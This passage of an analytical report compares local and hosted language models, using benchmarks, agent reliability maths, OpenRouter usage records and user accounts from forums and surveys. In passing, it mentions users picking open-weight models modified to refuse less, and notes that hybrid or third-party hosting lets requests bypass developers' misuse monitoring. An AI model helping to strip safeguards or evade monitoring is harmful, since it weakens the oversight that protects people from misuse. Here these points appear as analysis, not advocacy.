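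A larger local model, Qwen3.5-122B, came closer to Opus 4.6, averaging 80.3% across the study's eight benchmarks compared with 83.5% for Opus. The Qwen model's weights alone take up 61 GB at 4 bits, so it would need a machine like the 128 GB Mac.

An agent's success also depends on how it operates other software. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B completed 54.5% of 729 office tasks when it could type commands, but only 34.8% when it worked through web pages. It still did worse than the leading closed models. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues for running agents on personal devices, but acknowledges that small models remain far behind on open-ended science, loosely specified programming and tasks that need deep knowledge of the world.

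### Why small differences grow over many steps

Long tasks can turn a small difference in reliability into a large difference in results. *AgentStop* (2026), a study of agents on consumer devices, found that a local coding agent could take 50 to 60 model calls to finish one programming task. Suppose that a task has 50 steps and that a single mistake ruins it. If a hosted model gets each step right 99% of the time and a local one 97%, and the steps are independent, the chances of completing the task are:

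- hosted: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%
- local: 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

On a single question, few users would notice the 2-point difference. On this task, the hosted model succeeds almost three times as often.

Real agents can recover from some errors, which weakens the effect. A coding agent may run a test, see it fail and correct the code. If both models caught and fixed half of their mistakes, the stronger one would complete the task 78% of the time and the weaker one 47%. If they fixed nine in ten, the figures would be 95% and 86%. Local models should therefore do relatively well at long tasks with frequent, reliable checks. But a weaker model may be worse at noticing its mistakes, in which case recovery would help the stronger model more.

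Agents' mistakes in *MyPCBench* are not independent. Its tasks have 6.5 requirements on average. If agents met each requirement independently at the rate their partial credit implies, Opus would complete about 27% of tasks and the larger Qwen model less than 1%. They actually completed 55.4% and 7.6%. Failures cluster in the harder tasks, which leaves more of the easier ones complete. The calculation assuming independence explains why completion rates differ more between models than partial credit does, but it predicts the rates themselves poorly.

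### Dividing work between local and hosted models

Since local models do well on some requests and badly on others, a user could run the easy ones locally and send the rest to a host. *Intelligence per Watt* simulated this with 80.2 million queries, about a day's traffic. A router assigned each query either to one of four small models on Apple desktops or to Qwen3-235B on data-center processors. A perfect router would have kept 80.7% of the queries local, so the host would have seen fewer than one in five. It would have used 80.4% less energy and cost 73.8% less than sending everything to the large model. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time would have saved 64.3% of the energy and 59.0% of the cost.

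The results for the imperfect router are almost exactly 80% of those for the perfect one because the simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model. A routing mistake therefore reduces the savings but never produces a wrong answer. A real router will sometimes send a hard question to a small model, and the user may not notice that the answer is wrong.

The researchers point out that the savings come mainly from using smaller models, not from running them at home. In their tests, data-center processors used less energy than the Apple desktop for the same model and accuracy. A host could therefore make similar savings by sending easy queries to small models on its own servers. The large model in the simulation was open-weight, so the results also do not show how well a router would preserve the quality of a closed model's answers.

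A hybrid system can also divide a single request. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, designed one for questions about long documents, such as finding a financial ratio in a company's annual report. The local model reads the document, while the hosted model plans the work without seeing the full text. It works as follows:

1. The hosted model receives the question and writes a short program. The program runs on the user's machine, where it divides the document into sections and pairs each with a simple instruction, such as "find total revenue for 2015".
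2. The local model carries out these instructions in parallel. For each section, it either returns an answer with a citation or reports that the section contains nothing relevant. The program discards the empty results.
3. The hosted model reads the remaining answers. It then either answers the question or writes a new set of instructions.

The researchers tested the system on financial, medical and scientific documents, with GPT-4o as the hosted model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the local one. GPT-4o alone answered 72.4% of questions correctly at an average cost of 23.3 cents each. Llama alone answered 44.4% correctly. Together they answered 70.9% correctly for 4.2 cents per question, not counting the user's hardware and electricity. A simpler version, in which the two models only exchanged messages about the document, answered 63.0% correctly for less than a cent per question.

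The chat version did worse because the hosted model gave the small model complicated instructions over long texts. When the researchers split such instructions into separate requests, a small model's performance on a test task improved by 56 points. The small model also became less accurate as the text grew longer. These results are from 2025 and used older models, and newer small models probably need less help.

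If the law firm used this system to ask which clauses let a supplier raise its prices, the contract would stay on the laptop. The host would still receive the question and the extracted answers, which may be the most sensitive parts. Narayan and colleagues designed the system to reduce cost and say they do not address privacy. The split also limits misuse monitoring, since the host could not check the extracts against the document.

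### When switching is worth it

A user gains from a hosted model when the value of the extra success exceeds the extra price, the privacy cost and the effort of switching:

(hosted success rate − local success rate) × value of success > extra price + privacy cost + effort

Suppose a good contract summary saves a lawyer $50 of time, and a hosted model raises the chance of getting one by 5 percentage points. The expected gain is $2.50. At the GPT-5 prices given earlier, the request costs about two cents, so price hardly matters. The hosted model is worth using if the loss of privacy from sending the contract to a company, plus any extra effort, would cost the firm less than about $2.48. For a confidential contract, the loss of privacy could easily cost more. If the firm has promised its client not to share the text, no gain in quality would justify sending it.

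For a 50-step task worth $200, however, the hosted model adds about $78 in expected value, using the earlier example's success rates of 61% for the hosted model and 22% for the local one. Even if the hosted model costs $15 more to run, that leaves $63 to weigh against privacy and effort. The rule predicts that people will switch first for long, valuable tasks and keep short or sensitive ones local.

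Karmakar and Chatterjee estimated that Gemma 4 26B running on a Mac cost about 0.2 cents per task passed, including an allowance for the hardware, compared with 3.3 cents for GPT-5. One user would barely notice the difference, but a business with a million such tasks a month would save about $30,000.

Users can also try the local model first and send only its failures to a host. This works well when failures are easy to detect, as when a program does not pass its tests. It works badly for contract summaries, because a lawyer would have to read the contract to notice that a well-written summary omits a termination clause.

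## Usage records from a platform where users choose the model

If people weigh the extra success of a better model against its cost, they should pay for closed models on their most valuable tasks and use cheaper models for the rest. Tests of the models cannot show whether people do this, but records from the router company OpenRouter offer some evidence, because its customers can switch freely among hundreds of open-weight and closed models.

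### What OpenRouter records

Developers who use OpenRouter name a model in each request, so they can switch from GPT-5 to a DeepSeek model by changing that name. Nagle and Yue report that the service had more than 4 million developers in November 2025 and charged 5.5% on the credits they bought. When several companies host the chosen model, OpenRouter picks the host by default, favoring the cheaper ones.

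In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. They work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They could see each request's time, model, host, token count and speed, and whether the model called a tool, but not the prompt or reply. They took each customer's region from the billing address.

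OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of requests to learn what people ask for. The classifier reads up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and assigns it a topic, such as programming. The sample includes only customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount. A law firm with confidential contracts would probably decline, so the topic figures are likely to miss much sensitive work.

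### Open-weight models in 2025

Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Their share jumped after major releases, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and stayed up after the initial curiosity had passed. Much of the growth came from Chinese open-weight models, whose share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to almost 30% in some weeks of 2025.

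Small models' share of open-weight tokens fell, even though developers kept releasing them. Aubakirova and colleagues define small models as those with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Models with 15 to 70 billion parameters, which were hardly used before Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024, gained share, as did models with more than 70 billion.

Customers may have wanted more capable models. They may also have moved their small models onto their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count them. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, and that total use of small models may have grown. The rise of medium-sized models is slight evidence against a move to local hosting, since many of them also fit on a single gaming graphics card, but far more people own an ordinary laptop than such a card.

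Roleplay, which covers interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens. Programming was second at 15 to 20%. For Chinese models, roleplay made up about a third of tokens, and programming and technology together made up 39%. The paper counts adult content as roleplay, while the web version by Aubakirova and colleagues lists it as a separate category, so it is unclear exactly what the 52% includes.

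Closed models' share of roleplay tokens also fell, from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% in the study's most recent data. The researchers suggest that open-weight models appeal to roleplay users partly because they have fewer content filters. That would be displacement, meaning that users move to a less supervised model because a supervised one refused, watched or banned them. However, the data do not record refusals, and low prices would also draw these users to open-weight models, since roleplay uses huge numbers of tokens for entertainment.

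Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November, and closed models kept their lead in it. Anthropic's Claude models received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period, and programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use. Coding requests often contained more than 20,000 input tokens. A working program can save a developer hours, so people are probably willing to pay more for this kind of task.

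### Why some early users stay

Aubakirova and colleagues also grouped customers by the month in which they first used a model, then counted how many used it in each later month. Most groups shrank quickly. Two of the exceptions were the people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. About 40% of each group were still using the model five months later, well above the rate for people who started later.

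The researchers call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. Suppose a developer has a job that no existing model does well. The developer tries each new model until one succeeds, then builds prompts, software and working habits around it. When other models catch up, they offer too little to justify the effort of switching. People who start using the model later have less reason to stay, because by then several models can do the same work.

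OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fits this account closely. The users who adopted it at its July 2024 launch stayed, while most users in every later group left. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick never gained a group of users who stayed, which the researchers take to mean that neither model was the first to solve a demanding problem.

If the explanation is right, a capability lag of a few months can have effects that last much longer. If a closed model is the first to make a task possible, it may keep its users even after open-weight models can do the task too. The same would apply to someone who gave up on a local model and built a workflow around a hosted one. To win that person back, a local model would have to be better than the hosted one by enough to justify rebuilding the workflow.

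The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. The researchers know who stayed but not what they were doing, so they infer that a model suited a job because its users kept coming back. People who try a model in its first month may simply be heavier users, who would stay longer with any model. Even in the loyal groups, about three in five people had stopped using the model by the fifth month, though some of them may have moved to its successor. Several groups of DeepSeek users instead shrank and then partly recovered. They include people who started with R1 in April 2025, some of whom returned around the third month. Those who returned may have tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better or cheaper for their purposes.

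### Paying more for a lower score

Nagle and Yue studied the same platform from May to September 2025 using daily totals for each model. Closed models accounted for 79% of tokens and an estimated 96% of revenue. They estimated revenue by multiplying tokens by the lowest listed price. Weighted by use, closed models cost about six times as much per token as open-weight ones. In the week of September 14, the ten largest developers earned about $4.2 million through OpenRouter from their closed models and $142,000 from their open-weight models.

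Better performance did not seem to explain the difference. The open-weight models in use scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on the GPQA science questions. Many individual closed models also had an open-weight rival that was both cheaper and higher-scoring. Nagle and Yue call such closed models "dominated", and they identified them as follows:

1. For each week from June to August 2025, they listed the closed models in use, with their prices and benchmark scores.
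2. For each one, they looked for an open-weight model available that week that cost less and scored higher on a given benchmark.
3. Where they found one, they calculated what would happen if all the closed model's tokens moved to it. If there were several candidates, they chose the highest-scoring, the cheapest or the best value, and reported all three versions.
4. They repeated the exercise with four benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, LM Arena and the coding test LiveCodeBench.

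OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 67% on GPQA and 46% on LiveCodeBench, and cost $2.00 per million input tokens. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored 75% and 52% and cost $0.18, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Averaged over the four benchmarks, about 92% of closed models were dominated in this way, and these models accounted for 79% of closed-model tokens. Moving that use to the open-weight rivals would have cut the average price by 71% and raised the average score by 14%.

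Most of that improvement in scores comes from two tests. In LM Arena's user votes, the gain was between 1% and 4%. A typical user might not have noticed any improvement, though the saving would have been just as large.

Calling a model "dominated" also overstates what the method can show. Each benchmark is judged separately, so a model that loses on science questions but wins on code still counts as dominated in the science figures. None of the four benchmarks measures long agentic tasks, where closed models have tended to have their largest advantage. LiveCodeBench uses short puzzles from programming competitions, as Nagle and Yue note, rather than changes to a large existing program. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the most heavily used dominated models, and most of Claude's use was for programming and technology. Developers who paid extra for it may have known of strengths that the benchmarks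 did not measure.

Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons for users' choices and do not claim that those choices were mistakes. Some are reasonable preferences, such as wanting fewer invented facts, a supplier the customer can sue, or a model that already works with existing prompts. Others are gaps in knowledge, such as not having heard about a new model or wrongly believing that running an open model exposes a company's data to competitors. The researchers had only totals for each model, with no information about individual customers, so they could not observe these reasons or tell how much each one mattered.

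The researchers estimated the size of the unexplained preference. Among models with the same price and benchmark scores, open-weight models had 63% to 88% less use than closed ones. When the researchers let the effect of price and scores differ between open and closed models, the estimate still showed lower use of open-weight models but became statistically uncertain.

Price matters more than a simple comparison suggests, because more expensive models also tend to be better, which hides the effect of price. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concluded that demand hardly responds to price. When Nagle and Yue compared models with similar benchmark scores and the same openness, a 10% lower price went with roughly 9% to 12% more use. Neither figure proves that cutting a price would cause the increase.

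The paper's best-known estimate is that better choices would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. This applies OpenRouter's pattern to a market of $35.1 billion, which assumes that spending grew exponentially through the second half of the year. Under the paper's alternative assumption of linear growth, the market would be $21.2 billion and the saving about $15 billion. Customers could have made some of the saving without leaving closed models, by moving to newer and cheaper ones.

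### The shift in 2026

Within months, the open-weight share more than doubled from the roughly 30% that Aubakirova and colleagues thought was an equilibrium. The investor Tunguz reported in June 2026 that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of tokens in a snapshot of OpenRouter's data, counting only named models. An online tracker, *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), put the share at 60% in mid-June, up from 40% in March. The tracker covers the ten largest labs and classifies whole labs as open or closed, which may explain the difference.

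Two research papers support the direction of the change. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used records licensed from OpenRouter, in which open-weight models had 48.4% of tokens in the week of April 13, 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) tracked the combined share of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which fell from 62% in a week of January 2026 to 23% in the week of July 20. The other 77% included closed models from other companies as well as open-weight models.

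Open-weight models also gained share on Vercel's AI Gateway, which, like OpenRouter, routes requests to many models. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), they had 11% of the gateway's tokens in April, 29% in June and a single-day record of 62% on August 22. Their average share over the two months before that record was about half.

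Customers outside China also used Chinese models. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a Chinese business news report from 华尔街见闻, cites OpenRouter data showing that Chinese models accounted for about 58% of the tokens American companies used on the platform in July 2026, up from below 10% in early 2025.

Weekly traffic to the four American labs' closed models on OpenRouter nearly tripled between January and July 2026, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Their share still fell by more than half, because total traffic grew from 7.5 trillion to 58 trillion. Most of the shift therefore came from new use going to other models, though some customers did switch outright. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

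In the April week covered by Borri and colleagues, open-weight models accounted for nearly half the tokens but only 15.3% of the spending. 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026) reports September figures from the brokerage CLSA that show a similar gap for Chinese models, which were priced about 80% below American ones.

| Period | Models counted | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
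| May to September 2025 | Open-weight | 21% | 4% |
| Week of April 13, 2026 | Open-weight | 48% | 15% |
| September 2026 | Chinese | 65% | 30% |

The April figures imply that closed models still cost about five times as much per token. At that ratio, even with 69% of tokens, as in the June snapshot, open-weight models would receive only about 30% of spending.

Relative capability does not explain the shift well on its own. By Epoch AI's averages, the best open-weight models were about as far behind closed models in early 2026 as before, or slightly further. They may have become good enough for a lot of routine work despite that gap. A model that trails by several months in 2026 can still do things no model could do in early 2025.

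Agents probably contributed too, because they make price more important. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model calls a tool grew from almost nothing in 2024 to about half of OpenRouter's tokens by April 2026. They link the falling cost of these tokens partly to companies that sent agents' requests to cheaper models as the companies' bills rose. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that an agent's request uses about 15 times as many tokens as a person's. It also reports that the share of requests going to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens rose from 18% in January 2026 to 41% in June.

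The average prices that Nagle and Yue found in summer 2025 were $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones. At those prices, the law firm would save about two cents by summarizing its 12,000-token contract with an open-weight model. An agent that uses 10 million tokens to search the firm's files would cost $18.60 with a closed model and $2.30 with an open-weight one, so a firm that ran 1,000 such searches a month would save $16,300. A closed model is therefore the better choice for a long task only if success is worth enough to cover the larger bill, which may not be true of many long tasks, such as sorting old files.

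OpenRouter's rankings also suggest that price matters. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion of the platform's 172 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11, 2026. The next two models were also "Flash" versions, a label developers use for faster and cheaper models. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked eighth.

More recent reports sort models by country, which is an imperfect guide to openness because some Chinese models are closed. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Chinese models 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, or 53%. This share is probably a minimum because the counts seem to cover only the highest-ranked models. In the October report, the Chinese and American totals together came to only 106 trillion of 172 trillion tokens. Chinese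 use fell by 6.7% in the November week while total use rose by 8.2%, but one week is too short to show a change in trend.

### Use that the logs miss

Every request in these records went to a hosted model. The shift in 2026 was from closed models toward open-weight models on other companies' servers, which is not direct evidence about local use. If the law firm stopped using OpenRouter, its tokens would disappear from the logs whether it switched to a model on its laptop, signed a contract with Anthropic, or gave up on AI altogether. Local use could therefore have doubled or halved during the year without leaving a clear trace in the records.

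For oversight, the shift means that more requests bypass the developers' own monitoring, though the hosts and OpenRouter can still refuse them.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue compared it with three outside estimates and put its 2025 share at 0.3% to 1.06%. Borri and colleagues put it at about 2% of the world's tokens in spring 2026, or roughly 100 trillion a month out of 5 to 7 quadrillion. Google alone processed 3.2 quadrillion. Most people who use AI through a chat subscription never appear in OpenRouter's data, and large companies often buy directly from a developer.

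The customers who do appear in the records are unusual. In Borri and colleagues' data, the average account had used more than five models, and 70% of accounts had used at least two providers. People who choose a service built for switching are probably more willing than other users to try open-weight models. Nagle and Yue therefore expect closed models to have an even larger share elsewhere. For the same reason, the majority that open-weight models held on OpenRouter in 2026 need not have meant a majority of all hosted use.

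Token shares also give the most weight to whoever uses the most tokens. A company running agents all day can outweigh thousands of people who each ask a few questions, so a few large customers could move the totals by changing one setting. Free offers can also distort the figures. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of one comparison of programming use because it had given its model away for part of the period.

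Following individual accounts over time would show much more about switching than market shares do. This is possible with the records that Borri and colleagues licensed, which list each anonymous account's daily use of each model, but the researchers used them mainly to study stock prices. Tracking the accounts could show that a customer left a small open-weight model for Claude in a particular week, and whether the customer came back. To learn why, researchers would still need to ask the customer.

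## Users' accounts of leaving local models and returning

People who run models at home often write about why they do so, and some developers have answered surveys about their choice of models. These accounts are good evidence of motives but poor evidence of how many people switch, because most people who write about local models are still interested in them.

### Motives on r/LocalLLaMA

r/LocalLLaMA is a large Reddit forum about running and modifying open-weight models at home. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied what its members wrote between March 2023 and January 2025. After removing bots, deleted posts and trivial comments, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. They reduced these in three steps:

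1. Software grouped the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers kept 23 that bore on their questions.
2. Within those topics they took the posts with the most comments. They dropped posts that were only about closed models, operating-system trouble or particular consumer hardware.
3. One researcher read the remaining threads and tagged comments by theme, and the team met regularly to challenge the tags.

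This left 55 posts about openness and adoption and 79 about how members build things together. The researchers give the total as 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another, without explaining the difference. The second step probably removed some accounts of people switching. It could easily have excluded a member who gave up because of a graphics card, or who wrote only about moving to Claude.

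Users often ran models locally to have more control. One early ChatGPT user complained that OpenAI's updates had repeatedly broken prompts that used to work. A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it. Privacy mattered most to people with sensitive material, such as a member who used a model to support therapy patients. Another found it easier to run a model locally than to get the contract that US health privacy law requires with a host.

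Members also liked being able to experiment without worrying about the cost of each use. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API. Another reached the opposite conclusion about an Apple laptop, which would have to run a small model non-stop for six years to earn back its price against OpenAI's rates. They could both be right, because a machine working through a large batch can process many requests at once, while a laptop answering one person produces far fewer tokens. The first calculation leaves out the cost of hardware. At a saving of $380 per batch, a $2,500 graphics card would pay for itself on the seventh batch.

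Some members wanted fewer refusals. They called the filters on closed models paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used models that others had modified to refuse less, for purposes including horror stories and erotic roleplay. Researchers who study misuse consider removable safeguards a risk of open-weight models, but these users chose the models partly because the safeguards could be removed. Offenders also look for unrestricted models, and the forum posts cannot show how common such offenders are.

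The deterrents were mostly practical. Installing a model could mean following instructions spread over several code repositories, and one member gave up after learning that Ollama had no Windows version and needed a terminal. Members also found open-weight models weaker in general, even those that did well at a narrow task. A Finnish speaker knew of only one that was good at Finnish, and it had more than 300 billion parameters. Members thought closed APIs were cheaper for very long inputs because data centers process such inputs more efficiently.

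The researcher tagged 284 comments as being about tinkering, 144 about cost, 129 about privacy, 34 about censorship and 23 about performance. These counts are not a ranking of the motives, because they depend on which threads were in the sample. A long thread about someone's new tool, for example, adds many comments about tools. Of the 23 comments about performance, 12 said open models were better and 11 said closed ones were.

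The complaints about ability and installation are also dated. The Stanford tests showed that local models have improved a great deal since 2024, and Ollama now runs on Windows. The wish for privacy or for a model that stays the same does not depend on model quality, so those motives have probably lasted better.

### Programmers who tried to replace Claude or GPT

In June 2026 a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked *Has anyone replaced Claude/GPT with a local model for daily coding?* Tech Stackups' *Has Anyone Replaced Claude or GPT With a Local Model for Coding?* is based on the first 416 comments. For each model, tool or machine, it counts the people who reported using it themselves for local coding, counting each person once. Anthropic's Claude, one of the hosted models named in the question, drafted the article, and a person edited it.

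Alibaba's Qwen models were the most common, with 57 users, followed by Google's Gemma with 18. Only six people ran a DeepSeek model on their own hardware. Apple computers were the most common hardware, with 21 users, many of whom had 96 to 128 GB of memory. These commenters had better equipment than most people who might try a local model.

The tally does not show how many people had replaced Claude or GPT with a local model. Tech Stackups' impression from reading the thread was that most who tried did not consider a local model a full replacement for serious daily work, while dozens used one every day and were happy with it. Those who had not switched said that the usable context (the amount of text a model can work with at once) was too small, that the best open-weight models did not fit on their machines, or that they would lose too much by giving up the latest hosted model. The satisfied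 users most often mentioned confidential code, followed by freedom from quotas, long-term cost and being able to work offline.

Several satisfied users compared local models to the best hosted ones of 8 to 12 months earlier. This is close to the ten-month lag in ECI scores for a model that fits on a gaming card. People who agree on the size of the gap can therefore make opposite choices, depending on whether last year's quality is enough for their work.

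One programmer who did switch runs Qwen3.6 35B offline on a Mac with 128 GB of memory and used it to redesign a website. The programmer likened Qwen to a junior colleague who needs close guidance and Claude Opus to a senior one who helps with the architecture. Qwen often got stuck in loops and made errors when editing files. The programmer estimated that Opus made the work 15 times faster and Qwen 5 times faster, but accepted the slower pace because Qwen was private and, once the computer was paid for, free.

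Another commenter calculated that eight years of using Gemini 3 Flash would cost no more than such a Mac. Others replied that a computer has other uses, and that some companies can't legally send their data outside the company. In *Who uses open LLMs and coding assistants locally?*, a Hacker News thread from about November 2025, a person with a dedicated GPU server still found GPT-5 and Claude better, faster and cheaper.

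Users also disagreed about speed. Raschka, in *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, called about 40 tokens per second "totally usable". A commenter in cloudking's June thread had not switched, partly because machines without a good graphics card produced only 30 to 50. The commenter also complained about the wait before the first word appears, which probably explains the disagreement. A coding agent reads far more than it writes, so a machine that writes at an acceptable speed may still take a long time to read the project. Some users unknowingly had longer waits because a fault in their software made the model reread the whole conversation at every turn. Updates had fixed some of the causes.

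The counts from this thread depend on the method. In *local coding models*, Tunguz looked at the thread after it had passed 500 comments and found the coding harnesses Pi and OpenCode almost level, at 49% and 45%. The Tech Stackups tally counted 20 Pi users and 11 OpenCode users.

### One engineer's return to local models

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, had not tried local models for a long time because they had always disappointed her. In June 2026 she tried them again after reading how much they had improved. She described about four weeks of use in *Viability of local models for coding* (2026) and *Experiences with local models for coding* (2026).

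She mostly ran 4-bit models of about 30 billion parameters, on two Apple machines with 48 GB and 64 GB of memory. She first checked whether each model fit in memory, answered quickly enough and could use tools, then whether its code worked. Small coding jobs needed at least 32,000 tokens of context, and often 64,000. The models frequently got tool calls wrong, for example by using the wrong name for a file setting, but could usually correct their mistakes.

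Böckeler first asked the models to change a bar chart so that the tallest bars came first and labels along the bottom showed a running percentage. Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B sorted the bars easily but needed 15 minutes of back-and-forth to get the percentages right. A Qwen model with 80 billion parameters succeeded within about two and a half minutes, then crashed when she sent another message. Gemma 4 26B did best. But when she automated the test and gave each model one attempt per run without her help, Gemma 4 26B failed all three of its runs, while Qwen3.6 35B passed both of its runs.

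The second task, adding a chart of visitors' countries to a single file, looked easier. Böckeler first tried it through a harness and gave up several times after 8 to 12 minutes. She then pasted the file into an ordinary chat window and got a working answer in about six minutes, most of which the model spent retyping the 450 existing lines.

In automated runs of this task with the same settings, Qwen failed five times out of seven on the 48 GB machine but only once on the 64 GB machine. Böckeler could not explain the difference, which may be due to chance. If the 64 GB machine also had seven runs, two equally good machines would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

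Böckeler now uses Qwen for short scripts and small, precisely described changes, often after a larger model has made the plan. It did less well at building a game, failing once the logic became complicated. She concluded that local models were not yet a "plug and play" option and were still very far from larger models at agentic coding. She did not report giving the same two tasks to a hosted model, so her comparison rests on her wider experience. She saw one advantage in using the weaker model, which was that she reviewed its work more carefully and understood it better.

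Böckeler's colleague Jigar Jani does almost all his coding with a Qwen model of the same size on a 48 GB MacBook. He works on a real Python and React codebase and keeps improving his harness, including by using tools that help the model search the code. His experience suggests that more work on the setup could overcome some of what she saw as a lack of ability, although their projects also differed. The OpenJarvis tests suggest the same, since retuning the software recovered most of the accuracy that a small model had lost on everyday tasks.

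### What surveys ask

Surveys can reach people who never post about their models, but few include questions about local use. In May 2026, the research company SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open-weight models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The questions did not distinguish models by whose hardware they ran on, so the figures do not show how many developers used them locally.

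*Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that 30% of developers who chose open models did so mainly for lower cost and 28% mainly for privacy. 51% of open-model users had put the models into production, compared with 63% of closed-model users. Open-model users complained mainly about deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure, and seldom about the models' performance.

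SlashData argues that organizations cannot solve these problems simply by spending more. The share of closed-model users who reached production rose from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises, but for open models it rose only from 53% to 57%. If money or skilled staff were the obstacle, large enterprises should have done much better with open models too. The percentages are also consistent with large enterprises attempting harder projects, for which they need the best closed models.

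The survey also asked people why they had stopped using open models, and their answers are the closest this evidence comes to a count of reasons for leaving. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* (2026) says they most often blamed integration, maintenance and operational complexity, "not performance". IT之家's *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary, lists performance among the obstacles but says model capability was not the problem, so by performance it may mean speed. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it has an interest in showing that the models themselves are good enough. The survey may also have missed developers who tested an open model, found it too weak and never adopted it, because they may not think of themselves as having stopped using one.

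Respondents to other surveys give quality more weight. *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026), by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, found that AI engineers ranked quality as the most important thing about a model, followed by agentic ability and then cost. This is compatible with the SlashData results, because a developer can choose a model for its quality and then spend most of the next year struggling with the servers. Most of the engineers (87%) used several models, and 44% chose between them by type of task and 11% by cost.

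Company decision makers surveyed for McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* named security and compliance (56%) and doubts about long-term support (45%) as the main barriers to open-source AI. Hobbyists often run models locally for security, but a company may prefer a supplier that takes responsibility for it.

None of these surveys is representative of local use, and none covers the general public. Even very large developer surveys are not representative. Our World in Data warns that respondents to Stack Overflow's survey are not a random sample. The organizers of a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, expect that people who already use AI were more likely to take part.

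No published survey appears to have followed the same people as they moved between local and hosted models. SlashData's *Progression of how developers engage with AI* combines answers from more than 47,000 professional developers over six rounds from early 2024 to early 2026. Such results can show how developers changed as a group, but not whether a particular developer gave up on a local model in 2024 and tried again in 2026. The share of local users who leave, and the share of those who later return, are therefore unknown.

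### Who posts, and what they say

Forum accounts can make local models look more satisfying than they are. A lawyer who installed a model, got a poor summary and went back to ChatGPT is unlikely to join r/LocalLLaMA to say so. Suppose 1,000 people try a local model and 200 keep using it. If 10% of those who stay and 1% of those who leave each write a post about it, readers will find 20 posts from people who stayed and 8 from people who left. About 71% of the posts will come from people who stayed, although only 20% of those who tried the model did.

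The Hacker News question reduced this bias because it was directly about replacement and drew answers from people who had not switched. It still reached only people interested enough to open the thread. If members of r/LocalLLaMA resemble other Reddit users, they also tend to be younger and more often male than the public.

People may also misstate their reasons, or not know them. Privacy and cost sound more respectable than erotic roleplay or a liking for gadgets. Raschka lists being "a lot of fun" among the benefits of local use, but few people would give their employer that reason. In the Reddit sample, 42 comments were about roleplay and 284 about tinkering, yet roleplay made up about half of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. People may well do more roleplay than they discuss, although Reddit commenters and OpenRouter users are different groups and roleplay uses many tokens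 per person.

Similar caution applies when users say they chose a model for its quality, because many OpenRouter customers chose closed models that scored lower and cost more than open ones. Some users who cite quality may mean that the model was familiar.

### Which way each reason pushes

The table sorts the reasons from all these accounts. Privacy and control have their own row because so many people mention them.

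| Reason | Toward hosted models | Toward local models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Long or vaguely described tasks; less common languages | Small models are now good enough for short, precise tasks |
| Speed | Long waits when the input is long | Short requests on a good graphics card |
| Setup effort | Installation, memory limits, maintenance | A host's updates can break working prompts |
| Price | Cost of hardware; cheaper long inputs | Large batches; experiments; higher subscription prices |
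| Refusals | No one reported this | Filters on fiction and adult content |
| Privacy and control | Companies want a supplier to handle compliance | Confidential text; offline work; no risk of losing access |

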